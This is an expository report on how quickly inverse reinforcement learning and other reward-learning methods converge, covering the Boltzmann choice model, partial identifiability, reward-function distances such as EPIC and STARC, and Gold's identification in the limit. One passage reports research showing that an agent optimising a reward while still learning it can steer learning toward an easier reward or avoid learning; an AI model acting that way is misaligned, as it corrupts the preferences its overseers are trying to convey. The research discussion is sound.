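# How fast methods for learning human preferences from behaviour converge

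## Learning a reward function from choices

Value learning means inferring a person's reward function from data about that person. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, with higher numbers for what the person prefers more. The data can be nearly any behaviour that the person's preferences influence, such as taking one road home rather than another, picking the better of two video clips, or pushing a robot's arm away from a glass. The usual reason for learning a reward function is that small errors in a hand-written one can produce bad behaviour once a machine optimises it.

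The best-known form of the problem is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). IRL infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning computes good behaviour from a reward function. Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and began by describing all the reward functions that would make it so. There is always more than one such function.

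### Policies, demonstrations and other choices

IRL usually assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of someone making a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. An MDP has states (the situations the person can be in), actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards normally counting for somewhat less. For a commuter, the states might be junctions and the actions turns, with traffic making the results uncertain, and the reward function assigns a number to every minute of delay and every toll.

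A demonstration is a recorded choice, or sequence of choices, that the person makes in such a task. Two other common kinds of data are pairwise comparisons, in which the person sees two courses of action and picks one, and corrections, in which the person interrupts a machine's movement and changes it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that all three can be described as the person choosing from a set of options, each of which stands for a course of behaviour that has a reward. In a comparison, the set is explicit and has two members. In a demonstration, the set is not listed and contains everything the person could have done. In a correction, it contains every push the person could have given the machine, and the learner has to work out the full movement each push would lead to before it can assign the push a reward.

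Jeon and colleagues point out that when the options a person chose from are not stated, the learner may get them wrong. Someone who takes the bus every day may prefer it to driving, or may not own a car.

### The Boltzmann choice model

To infer rewards from choices, a learner needs an assumption about how the person chooses. The simplest is that the person always takes the best option. Each choice then implies that the chosen option has at least as high a reward as every alternative. But people sometimes choose a worse option by mistake. If someone picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday from the same menu, only reward functions that rate A and B equally fit both choices. With enough such mistakes, the learner concludes that the person has no preferences at all.

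Most methods therefore use the Boltzmann choice model, in which the person picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(β · r(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β · r(j))

Here r(i) is the reward of option i, the sum runs over all the options on offer, and β is a number for the person's consistency, that is, how reliably she picks the better option. A β of 0 describes someone who chooses at random, and as β grows without limit all the probability moves to the best option. In between, a mistake is less likely the more it costs. Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

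ln [P(i) / P(j)] = β · [r(i) − r(j)]

so what the frequencies of choice fix is the differences between rewards, multiplied by β. Adding five to every reward changes nothing that the person does.

In an MDP, the formula applies to each action in turn, with the action's reward plus the expected future reward in the exponent. The probability of the whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

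Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann model from the assumption that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. Of all the ways of choosing that satisfy this condition, the Boltzmann model has the greatest entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond the condition itself. A wider margin means a lower β. This is a decent argument for using the model as a default when one knows little about the person, but it is not evidence that people choose this way. The value of β is also an assumption. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of data.

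Given the model, the learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function. After each choice, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that choice under that candidate, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

### Three options, two people

A small example is enough to show most of what matters about speed. A person chooses again and again among three options, A, B and C, whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1. The Boltzmann model gives these probabilities for a person with β = 1 and for a more consistent person with β = 3:

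| | A (reward 1) | B (reward 0) | C (reward −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| β = 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.0024 |

The second person chooses better than the first, and her choices are better for learning which option is best but worse for learning how bad C is. She picks C about once in 424 choices, against once in 11 for the first person, so there is a 79% chance that a hundred of her choices will not include C at all. In that case, a learner that simply looks for the best-fitting rewards would put C's reward at minus infinity. A Bayesian learner would put it below B, but its starting assumptions would determine how far below.

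The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose the learner knows β and compares the true rewards with one false alternative, starting from even odds. Each choice multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities that the rival reward functions give it. The average logarithm of that ratio is the evidence per choice, and from it follows roughly how many choices it takes to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the truth:

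| False alternative | Choices needed at β = 1 | Choices needed at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B swapped | 7 | 1 |
| B and C swapped | 19 | 22 |
| C at −2 instead of −1 | 95 | 620 |

The more consistent person reveals her favourite almost at once, needs about as many choices as the other person to show that she prefers B to C, and needs more than six times as many to show how bad C is. Which of the two is faster to learn from therefore depends on what the learner has to know. It also depends on the kind of data. If the β = 3 person is offered only B and C, as in a pairwise comparison, she picks B 95 times in 100, so a few answers settle the order, which was hard to see when she could choose A and usually did.

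Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove an extreme version of the same point in *Human irrationality*. There are tasks with one state, two actions and any number of candidate reward functions in which a perfectly rational person's policy carries no information about the reward, while a Boltzmann chooser's policy identifies it completely. If the first action is better under every candidate, the rational person always takes it. At β = 1, the Boltzmann chooser takes it 73% of the time if the gap in reward is 1, 88% if the gap is 2 and 95% if it is 3, so the gap can be calculated from the frequency. This result concerns the exact policy, which a learner could know only from unlimited data, so on its own it does not establish that anyone learns faster from an erratic person.

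Their driving simulation comes closer to that, though its drivers are short-sighted rather than prone to random error. Simulated drivers had to merge into traffic, each with one of four reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved almost the same under all four, so their behaviour gave the learner almost no information (0.004 on a scale where full knowledge is about 1.39). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their behaviour gave 0.696 on the same scale. In both cases the learner had the correct model of how far ahead the driver planned, but it would know much less about a real person's planning.

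### Settling, being right, and being soon

"Convergence" covers three separate questions: whether the learner's estimate of the reward function settles, whether it settles on the right one, and how many choices that takes.

A learner that ignores the data and declares all three options equal converges immediately, but to the wrong answer. A more realistic example is a learner that assumes β = 1 while watching the β = 3 person. She picks A about 20 times as often as B, which is a log ratio of 3, so the learner concludes that their rewards differ by 3. With more data it becomes increasingly certain that the rewards are 3, 0 and −3. The ranking is right, but the sizes are three times too large. This does no harm when picking from the menu, but a system that had to decide how much to spend on preventing C would spend far too much. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay that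 introduces a series of papers on these problems, also separates accuracy from speed. It distinguishes whether a method is guaranteed to converge to an accurate enough reward function, and what errors persist in the limit if it is not, from the method's sample complexity, which is the number of observations that suffices for a stated error with a stated probability.

A learner may settle on the right answer without being able to know that it has, a situation William James described with the phrase "no bell tolls". The standard example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), is an ornithologist who conjectures that all ravens are black and drops the conjecture if she sees a raven of another colour. This method eventually reaches the correct answer and keeps it, whether or not all ravens are black. But if they are all black, she can never be certain of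 it, because the next one might be white.

A guarantee of eventual convergence also doesn't limit how long a learner can be wrong. A learner could name C as the person's favourite for a million choices, then switch to a sensible method and still converge. *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) reports Rudolf Carnap's 1945 objection that norms for the long run don't help with the short run, which is what we care about. One answer is to make speed a goal in its own right, as Schulte (2001) does in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*. He finds that speed can conflict with avoiding retractions. In his simplest case, an inquirer knows that either all emeralds are green or those examined from a certain date on will be blue. She can wait for the date and never have to retract anything, or she can say "green" now, which may be right from the first day but may need retracting. Waiting is much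 more attractive if the date is a week away than if it is twenty years away.

The short run matters in value learning because a system may have to act before its estimates converge. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning human values from behaviour well enough to outperform people at pursuing them, lists the danger of acting on a learned utility function "before it has converged". It says this problem can be ignored only by assuming as much data and computing power as desired, which no real system has. Suppose a system has watched the β = 3 person make a hundred choices, none of them C. It must now choose for her between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6. With C at its true value of −1, the gamble is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and B is better. If the system estimates C at −0.5, it values the gamble at 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1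 and takes it. The data do little to rule out this estimate, since a hundred choices without a C have probability 0.79 if C is worth −1 and 0.35 if it is worth −0.5.

Acting early can also interfere with learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent that optimises its reward function while still learning it may steer the learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, or avoid learning. A slow method also leaves more time for the person's preferences to change.

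All this suggests an order for checking a claim that one method is faster than another. The target comes first, because a method can be quick to reach one target and never reach another. The method in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) performs close to an expert's level after a small number of iterations, but it may never recover the expert's reward function. The second step is to check whether any amount of the available data would be enough to reach the target. If a person never errs and always has her favourite option, A, available, her choices will never show how she ranks B and C. Counting the observations needed is worthwhile only for targets that pass this test. The count holds only under certain assumptions about the person, as the example of the learner with the wrong β showed, so those assumptions need checking next. Measurement comes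 last, and it is difficult with real people because there is no list of true rewards to compare the estimate with.

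## Choosing which preferences the data can settle

We can compare the speeds of two methods only if they have the same target. If one method identifies the β = 3 person's favourite after two choices and another needs six hundred choices to estimate how bad C is for her, the first isn't faster, because the two have different targets. Once two methods share a target, we should check whether the available data can determine it.

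*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether a kind of data can settle the preferences that a particular use depends on. Two reward functions are equivalent for a kind of data if they would lead to exactly the same data, however much the learner collected. They are equivalent for a use if they give the same result in it, such as the same recommended option. The data are sufficient for the use if every two reward functions that are equivalent for the data are also equivalent for the use. Otherwise, a learner can end up with a reward function that fits all the data it will ever get and still gives the wrong result.

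### Four targets, from weak to strong

The least a system can usefully learn is which option a person likes best. This is enough if the system always chooses for the person from the same menu. If the person likes A best, any reward function that ranks A first will do. If options can drop out of the menu, the system needs the full ranking so that it can choose whether to offer B or C when A has run out.

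A ranking is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the choice is between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. If the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, the gamble is worth 0.4 and beats B. If B's reward is 0.9 instead, the ranking is the same but B beats the gamble. The right choice depends on the ratios of the reward differences, since doubling all three rewards doubles both sides of the comparison. The absolute size of the differences matters when the system has to weigh them against something with its own units, such as a price.

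The strongest target is a reward function that predicts what the person will do in environments where nobody has observed her. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this target with the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that patterns in people's behaviour under one policy may not persist under another, because people adapt. For example, a city that wants to know how commuters will respond to a new toll needs to know how much they value time and money, which it can't infer from their present routes.

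Whether a stronger target is worth the extra data depends on how the inferred preferences will be used. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that if the aim is only to imitate someone, it doesn't fundamentally matter whether the inferred preferences are her real ones, as long as they help with the imitation. It matters a great deal if the aim is to find out what she wants.

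### Changes of reward that leave behaviour the same

Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in a choice from a menu or in a task that never ends. It can matter in a task that the person can end. For example, adding 5 to the reward for every minute of a journey may make the longest route the best.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change what a perfectly rational person chooses. It does change how often a Boltzmann chooser makes mistakes, but only a learner that knows β can use this to infer the scale of the rewards. As the learner with the wrong β showed, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 with β = 3 produce the same choices as rewards of 3, 0 and −3 with β = 1. If β is unknown, no number of choices from this menu can distinguish the two cases. This is a mild form of a wider ambiguity between what a person wants and how she errs. The choices still determine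 the ranking of the options and the ratios of the differences between their rewards, which is enough for choosing between gambles. A payment of known worth would also determine the scale. If the person chooses A and B equally often once B comes with a payment worth 1, then A's reward is 1 higher than B's, whatever β is.

Potential shaping is harder to spot. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by

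γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. Consider a commuter with two states, home and office, and γ = 0.5. The potential is 0 at home and 2 at the office.

| State and action | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| At home, stay | 0 | 0 |
| At home, travel to the office | −1 | −1 + 0.5 · 2 − 0 = 0 |
| At the office, stay | 2 | 2 + 0.5 · 2 − 2 = 1 |
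| At the office, travel home | −1 | −1 + 0.5 · 0 − 2 = −3 |

With the original rewards, staying at the office for ever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. Setting out from home is therefore worth −1 + 0.5 · 4 = 1, and waiting one step before setting out is worth 0.5. With the shaped rewards, staying at the office is worth 2, setting out is worth 0 + 0.5 · 2 = 1, and waiting is again worth 0.5. At the office, staying is worth 4.5 more than leaving in both cases. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 also makes mistakes equally often under both reward functions, setting out from home 62% of the time, even though only the original rewards describe someone who minds the journey.

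The difference shows when the environment changes. Suppose only one in four attempts to reach the office succeeds during a rail strike, and each attempt costs as much as a journey. With the original rewards, an attempt costs 1 and gives a one-in-four chance of reaching an office worth 0.5 · 4 = 2, so the commuter should stay at home. If setting out costs 0, she should keep trying.

Strictly, the shaping formula gives the right answer here too, because it leaves the reward for a failed journey from home to home at −1. But a learner that has observed only successful journeys has no evidence about failed ones, and may assign the reward of 0 to setting out, whatever happens next. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose an action in some state has different transition probabilities in the old and new environments. Then, for any number, some reward function fits all the behaviour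 in the old environment and gives that action in that state an expected reward equal to that number in the new one. The result depends on allowing rewards to vary with the next state, as they do in the shaping formula.

### How much a second environment settles

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much one environment leaves open when rewards depend only on the state and the action. The person in their model follows the Boltzmann formula, but her plans also include a bonus for keeping her choices varied, and the learner knows her β. With n states and k actions there are n · k rewards to find. The person's policy supplies only n · (k − 1) independent probabilities, since those in each state sum to 1. This leaves n free numbers, one for each state. For any values v(s) that one cares to assign to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π together with those values:

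r(s, a) = (1/β) · ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′|s, a) · v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In the commuting example there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, so two numbers are free. One amounts to adding a constant. The other trades the cost of the journey against the pleasure of being at the office.

Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment removes all of this freedom except the constant if the two environments differ enough in their transition probabilities or discount factors. The exact condition is that no change of v in one environment has the same effect on the rewards as a change of v in the other, unless at least one of the changes is the same in every state. The strike meets this condition, so observing the commuter on both ordinary days and strike days would show how much she dislikes the journey.

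However, passing the test reveals little about how fast the estimate converges. If the strike stopped one journey in a hundred instead of three in four, the solution would still be unique, but an error in the measured frequencies would cause about 75 times as much error in the estimate. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the same accuracy would require roughly 5,600 times as many.

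The environment the data come from also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two environments, A and B. A reward function learned in A works in both, but one learned in B can fail in A, even after unlimited feedback. A learner that can choose its environments may therefore need less data, as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) found in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

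*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows what could not be learned about a person's reward function even by observing her in every possible task, when rewards depend only on the state. A task consists of an environment and a known task reward, and the person maximises the sum of the task reward and her own reward θ. The paper proves that two reward functions θ and θ′ lead to the same optimal policies in all tasks if and only if θ − θ′ is the same constant in every state.

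One half of the proof holds because the person is always in some state, so adding a constant to every state's reward adds the same amount to the value of every policy. The other half uses −θ′ as the task reward. Someone whose own reward is θ′ then gets 0 everywhere and is indifferent between all policies. If θ differs from θ′ by more than a constant, someone with reward θ still prefers one state to another, and her choice will reveal this in an environment where she can either stay in the worse state or move to the better one.

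This test can rule out rescaled versions of the true rewards, even if the person is perfectly rational. Suppose states A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the rival hypothesis is 2, 0 and −2. Adding a task reward of 1.5 to B makes B better than A under the true rewards but worse than A under the rival. The known task reward plays the same role as the payment in the menu example. The data still can't determine a constant added to every state's reward, but Amin and colleagues consider this unimportant, since knowing θ up to a constant is enough to act optimally for the person in any new task.

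### What each kind of data leaves open

Within a single environment, the remaining ambiguity depends on the kind of data. The table gives the main results of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited data, assuming β is known wherever the person is a Boltzmann chooser. In every row, the data also cannot determine the rewards for steps that can never occur.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by someone who never errs | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states she visits |
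| Demonstrations by a Boltzmann chooser | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between an action's possible next states that keep its average the same |
| A Boltzmann chooser's comparisons of complete courses of behaviour | Shaping with an equal potential in all starting states |
| A Boltzmann chooser's comparisons of fragments of behaviour | Nothing further |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | At least positive scaling; in some environments, any change that preserves order and keeps zero at zero |
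| Error-free choices between lotteries over complete courses | Shaping with an equal potential in all starting states, and positive scaling |

Comparisons in which people sometimes make mistakes leave less about their preferences undetermined than comparisons without mistakes, for the same reason as in Chan and colleagues' example. This advantage depends heavily on the Boltzmann model, in which mistakes become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. Someone who picks the worse option 5% of the time, whatever the gap, reveals only how she ranks the options.

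Most of these ambiguities are harmless if the learned preferences are only used to compute an optimal policy for the same environment. Error-free comparisons are the exception, because they give only an order of preference, which is not enough when actions have uncertain results. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two kinds of data with different ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than either kind alone. But most kinds have similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so adding a second environment is likely to help more than adding a second kind of data. These results don't show which kinds of data lead to faster convergence, and Skalse and colleagues leave to future work how much information a finite sample of each contains.

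### When finite choices lead to one preference

Economists have studied a simpler case, in which an experimenter offers a subject pairs of alternatives and records each choice. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) ask when estimates from more and more of these choices must approach a single true preference. They define a preference as a rule that determines, for any two alternatives, which is at least as good. There may be infinitely many alternatives, such as all the lotteries over A, B and C.

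In their first model the subject never acts against his preference. The experimenter starts with a class of candidate preferences and, after each choice, picks any candidate that fits all the choices so far. Whichever ones she picks, they converge to the subject's true preference if it is in the class and four conditions hold:

- The set of alternatives is mathematically well behaved (locally compact, separable and completely metrizable). Most economic settings satisfy this, including lotteries over a finite set of prizes.
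- Every candidate is locally strict. This means that whenever x is at least as good as y, there are alternatives as close as one likes to x and y of which the first is strictly better. The condition excludes broad regions of indifference, and in particular total indifference, which would fit any choices at all.
- The class is closed, so that a sequence of candidates can't converge to a preference outside it. This excludes some very flexible classes, such as the class of all locally strict preferences.
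- The alternatives on offer come arbitrarily close to every alternative, and every pair of them eventually comes up. This excludes experiments that leave a region untested.

The need for a closed class is the least obvious. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, the subject prefers larger numbers, and no question includes 0 itself. Consider a candidate preference that ranks 0 equal to 1 and prefers larger numbers everywhere except in a short stretch next to 0, where it prefers smaller ones. It fits all the answers as long as the stretch ends below the smallest number tested so far. If the experimenter keeps picking such candidates with shorter and shorter stretches, her estimates will converge to a preference in which 0 is as good as 1. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, emphasises that the complete infinite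 set of answers could settle the matter even where no finite number of them does. It also finds that reward numbers are harder to recover than preferences. Under its conditions every fitting preference converges, but the numbers that represent it converge only if the experimenter selects them carefully.

The three options of the running example don't meet these conditions. The only option close to A is A itself, which is not strictly better than itself, so no preference over three separate options is locally strict. Lotteries over the three options do meet the conditions if the candidates are all the preferences that rank lotteries by expected reward, except total indifference. The estimates then converge to the right ratio of reward differences. Chambers and colleagues fix the scale by convention, so rewards of 1, 0, −1 and 3, 0, −3 count as the same preference.

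In their second model, the subject makes mistakes and the pairs come up at random. The experimenter picks the candidate preference that conflicts with the fewest observed choices. This estimate converges to the true preference if the pairs are drawn from the whole set of alternatives, are almost never tied, and the subject is more likely to pick the better alternative than the worse one in every pair. The experimenter does not need β or the Boltzmann formula. The guarantee fails if the subject usually picks the worse alternative in some kinds of pair.

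Convergence of this kind, like Gold's identification in the limit, comes without a date. Chambers and colleagues add one for classes that are not too rich, meaning that they have a finite VC dimension: beyond some number of pairs, no candidates in the class can account for every possible pattern of answers. The number of choices that suffices for an error below η, with probability at least 1 − δ, then grows no faster than

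(1 / r(η)²) · ln(1/δ)

Here r(η) measures how hard the nearest rivals are to exclude. It is the smallest amount by which the subject's choices agree more often with his true preference than with one at least η away. For expected-reward preferences over d prizes, with lotteries drawn uniformly, the bound becomes

(1/η)^(8(d − 1) + 4k) · ln(1/δ)

The number k is 0 if the subject's accuracy stays clearly above one half in every pair. It is 1 if his accuracy exceeds one half by an amount proportional to the gap in value, as a Boltzmann chooser's does when the gap is small. With three prizes and k = 1, the exponent is 20, so halving the permitted error multiplies the upper bound on the number of choices by about a million. The method assumes very little about mistakes, and it may need far fewer choices than the bound allows. Comparing two such bounds therefore doesn't show which method is faster.

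### Distances between reward functions

Measuring how close a learner has come to its target requires a distance between reward functions. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers puts 3, 0, −3 far from 1, 0, −1, even if scale doesn't matter for the intended use. A pseudometric can avoid this because it allows zero distance between different reward functions, so it can treat a whole equivalence class as one point.

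*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which converts each of two reward functions into a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms and takes √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance, which removes the effect of scale. The STARC distances, from *STARC* (2023), use the environment's transition probabilities to compute the standard forms. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version that then divides each standard form by its length and halves the distance between the results. A value near 0 means that the two reward functions rank policies in nearly the same order, and a value near 1 means nearly the opposite order.

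For a single choice among three options, with equal weight on each, EPIC and this form of STARC give the same number. Suppose three methods have each seen the same number of choices, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1:

| Estimate for A, B, C | Ordinary distance | EPIC or STARC distance | Loss when choosing from the full menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, −3 | 2.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1.1, −1 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 1 |
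| 1, −1, 0 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0 |

Ordinary distance ranks the method that estimates 1, 1.1, −1 first and the one that estimates 3, 0, −3 last. By EPIC or STARC, 3, 0, −3 is perfect and 1, −1, 0 is the worst. For someone who only wants the right option from the full menu, 1, −1, 0 is as good as perfect, and 1, 1.1, −1 is the only failure, because it leads the system to recommend B. If A runs out, 1, −1, 0 becomes the only failure instead. The winner of a benchmark that counts the choices each method needs to get below some threshold will therefore depend on the distance, and *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) sensibly uses a different distance for each use.

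For ranking policies in a known environment, STARC has the better guarantee. A small STARC distance is both necessary and sufficient for two reward functions to order policies similarly, whereas EPIC's guarantee holds in only one direction. A small EPIC distance limits how much reward the best policy for the learned reward function can lose. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also criticises EPIC for evaluating learned reward functions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. In the experiments of *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, however, the EPIC distance to the true reward predicted how well the resulting policies performed, even in environments that the learner had not encountered.

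Because STARC uses the transition probabilities, each STARC distance applies to only one environment. The distance between the commuter's two reward functions is 0 on ordinary days, but it is nonzero during the strike if the learner attaches the cost of the journey to setting out.

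## What identification in the limit can and cannot rank

A distance measures how far a learner still is from the right preferences. Learning theory also has an older and stricter standard, called identification in the limit, under which an almost correct answer is still wrong. E. Mark Gold proposed it in 1967, partly as a model of how children learn to speak.

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The learner knows a collection of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives an endless stream of examples and names a candidate after each one. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) divides success into two requirements. The learner must eventually settle on one answer, and that answer must correctly describe the target. It must succeed whatever order the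 examples come in and however often they repeat.

Identifying a single language is trivial, because a learner that always answers "English" identifies English. Gold therefore applied the standard to collections of languages. A collection is identifiable in the limit if one learner succeeds with every language in it.

### Positive and labelled examples

Gold studied two kinds of stream. A text contains every string of the target language at least once and nothing else, so the learner sees only positive examples. An informant contains every possible string, each with a label for whether it belongs to the target.

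With an informant, a learner can identify any countable collection of languages, meaning one that can be put in a numbered list. The method is identification by enumeration, which *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* defines as keeping a fixed list of hypotheses and always guessing the first one that fits the data so far. The data eventually rule out every wrong language listed before the target, because each one misclassifies some string. Once the learner reaches the target, it keeps that guess, because the target fits every later example.

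A text is much weaker, because no example in it can contradict a guess that is too large. If the target is the set of English sentences with fewer than ten words and the learner guesses all of English, every example it sees will fit the guess. Gold proved that, for some simple collections of languages, this prevents any learner from identifying every member from a text. One such collection consists of finite languages L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each containing the one before, together with their infinite union L∞. Suppose a learner could identify them all. If it is shown the strings of L₁ over and over, it must eventually name L₁. If it is then shown the strings of L₂ over and over, it must eventually name L₂, and so on. Every string of L∞ eventually appears, so the whole stream is a text for L∞, but the learner never stops changing its guess and so fails to identify L∞.

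In 1980 Dana Angluin found exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from texts. Her condition, as stated in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), is that each language L in the collection has a tell-tale, a finite set T of strings from L such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen all of T, it can guess L without risking that the true language is a smaller one inside it. A learner that is a computer program also needs a procedure that lists the tell-tales. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings fits inside one of the finite languages.

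### From languages to preferences

No published work appears to apply Gold's criterion directly to inferring reward functions, so the translation here is this report's own. Each string becomes a menu paired with the option the person chose from it, such as "A from {A, B}". Her language is the set of all the choices she might make. Reward functions that give the same language are equivalent, and each equivalence class is one candidate.

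*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) distinguishes learners that settle on one correct description from learners that may switch forever between correct descriptions. Using equivalence classes also makes this distinction unnecessary. A learner that alternates between the rewards 1, 0, −1 and 2, 0, −2 fails the requirement to settle if each list of numbers is a separate hypothesis. If the hypothesis is the ranking, it stays the same throughout, because both lists give the same ranking.

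Suppose the person in the running example makes no mistakes and has no ties in her ranking, so she always takes the best option on the menu. There are six possible rankings of A, B and C, where ABC means the ranking with A first and C last. As before, her choices from the full menu {A, B, C} alone can't separate ABC from ACB.

The three pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} are enough to determine the ranking, because each of the six rankings gives a different set of choices. A learner that always names a ranking consistent with the choices so far will be right by the time each pair has come up once, and may be right sooner. For example, only the ranking ABC is consistent with choosing A from {A, B} and B from {B, C}.

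Whether choices work like positive or labelled examples depends on ties. If ties are impossible, a learner who sees a person choose A from {A, B} can infer that she would never take B from that menu. Each choice therefore labels every option on offer, and the stream works like an informant. If she may be indifferent, and varies her choice when she is, the same choice leaves open whether she would take B on another day, so the stream is a text.

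Ties create the danger that Angluin's condition guards against. An indifferent person might make all the same choices as someone who strictly prefers A to B. If a learner guesses that A and B are tied when the person really prefers A, none of her choices will ever contradict the guess. Identification by enumeration gets stuck like this whenever a tie comes too early on the list, and *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* remarks that the method is not very powerful for texts in general. A learner can avoid the problem by guessing a tie only after seeing choices in both directions. This always works with three options, because the candidates are finite in number and every finite collection is identifiable from texts.

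With infinitely many options, identification in the limit may be impossible. A diner might face menus that each offer plain rice and one dish from an endless list. One candidate preference is that she is indifferent between rice and every dish. For each dish, another candidate is that she always prefers rice to that dish and is indifferent otherwise. Charikar and colleagues build an example with the same structure from whole numbers, and Angluin's condition fails. However many dishes the diner has eaten, she may dislike one she hasn't tried. If a learner concludes too readily that she dislikes nothing, it will stay wrong about some diners forever. If it keeps guessing that she dislikes the next untried dish, it will never settle on the right answer for a diner who dislikes nothing. Labels would solve the problem, because if the diner said whether she would ever choose each dish over rice,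 the learner could assume that she dislikes nothing until she named a dish she would never choose.

The possible rankings of finitely many options can be listed, but the possible ratios of reward differences can't. One such ratio is the break-even probability p, at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. If A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, p is 0.5. Her choices between B and various gambles show whether p lies above or below each gamble's probability of A. If the learner knows that p is a fraction of two whole numbers, enumeration identifies it, because any false fraction implies the wrong choice for a gamble whose probability of A lies between that fraction and p.

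If p can be any number between 0 and 1, exact identification is impossible. Suppose every gamble on offer has a rational probability. Then there are only countably many finite records of choices, so a given learner can make only countably many guesses. There are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1, so the learner would never guess almost all of them. The sensible replacement is approximate identification, which requires that for any margin of error, however small, the learner's guesses eventually stay within that margin. Chambers and colleagues prove this kind of convergence for their estimates of preferences.

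### A pass or a fail

Gold's criterion can rank kinds of data. Labelled examples let a learner identify every collection it could identify from positive examples, and many more. The criterion can also separate the preferences a learner can eventually identify from a given kind of choice from those it never can, which is useful to know before working out how many observations are needed.

Identification in the limit can't rank two learners that both pass. A learner that wastes its first million choices, like the earlier one that kept naming C, still passes. Comparing how many collections each learner passes for doesn't help either, because the delayed learner passes for the same collections as it would without the delay.

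Learning theorists have proposed several refinements that do take account of speed or effort. Gold's own compares two learners on every stream.

### Comparing learners stream by stream

*Optimal Language Learning* (Case and Moelius, 2008) defines a learner as optimal for a collection if no other learner needs as little of every stream and less of at least one. This excludes some wasteful learners, such as one that gives no answer for a million choices and then copies a consistent learner. The learner it copies never converges later and often converges much earlier.

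Rolf Wiehagen identified three properties that optimal learners share in a related problem, learning functions from their values. These learners guess only functions in the collection, every guess fits the data so far, and they never abandon a correct guess. Case and Moelius report that these properties are still sufficient for optimality in learning languages from texts, but that some optimal learners lack them.

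When a learner watches a person with strict preferences, these properties are sufficient to ensure that a rival can be faster on one stream only if it is slower on another. Suppose a rival settles on the right ranking earlier on some stream. Just before the learner settles, it holds a wrong ranking that fits all the choices so far, while the rival already has the right one. A person who actually had the learner's ranking would have made the same choices up to then. On her stream, the learner already has the right ranking and keeps it, while the rival still has to find it.

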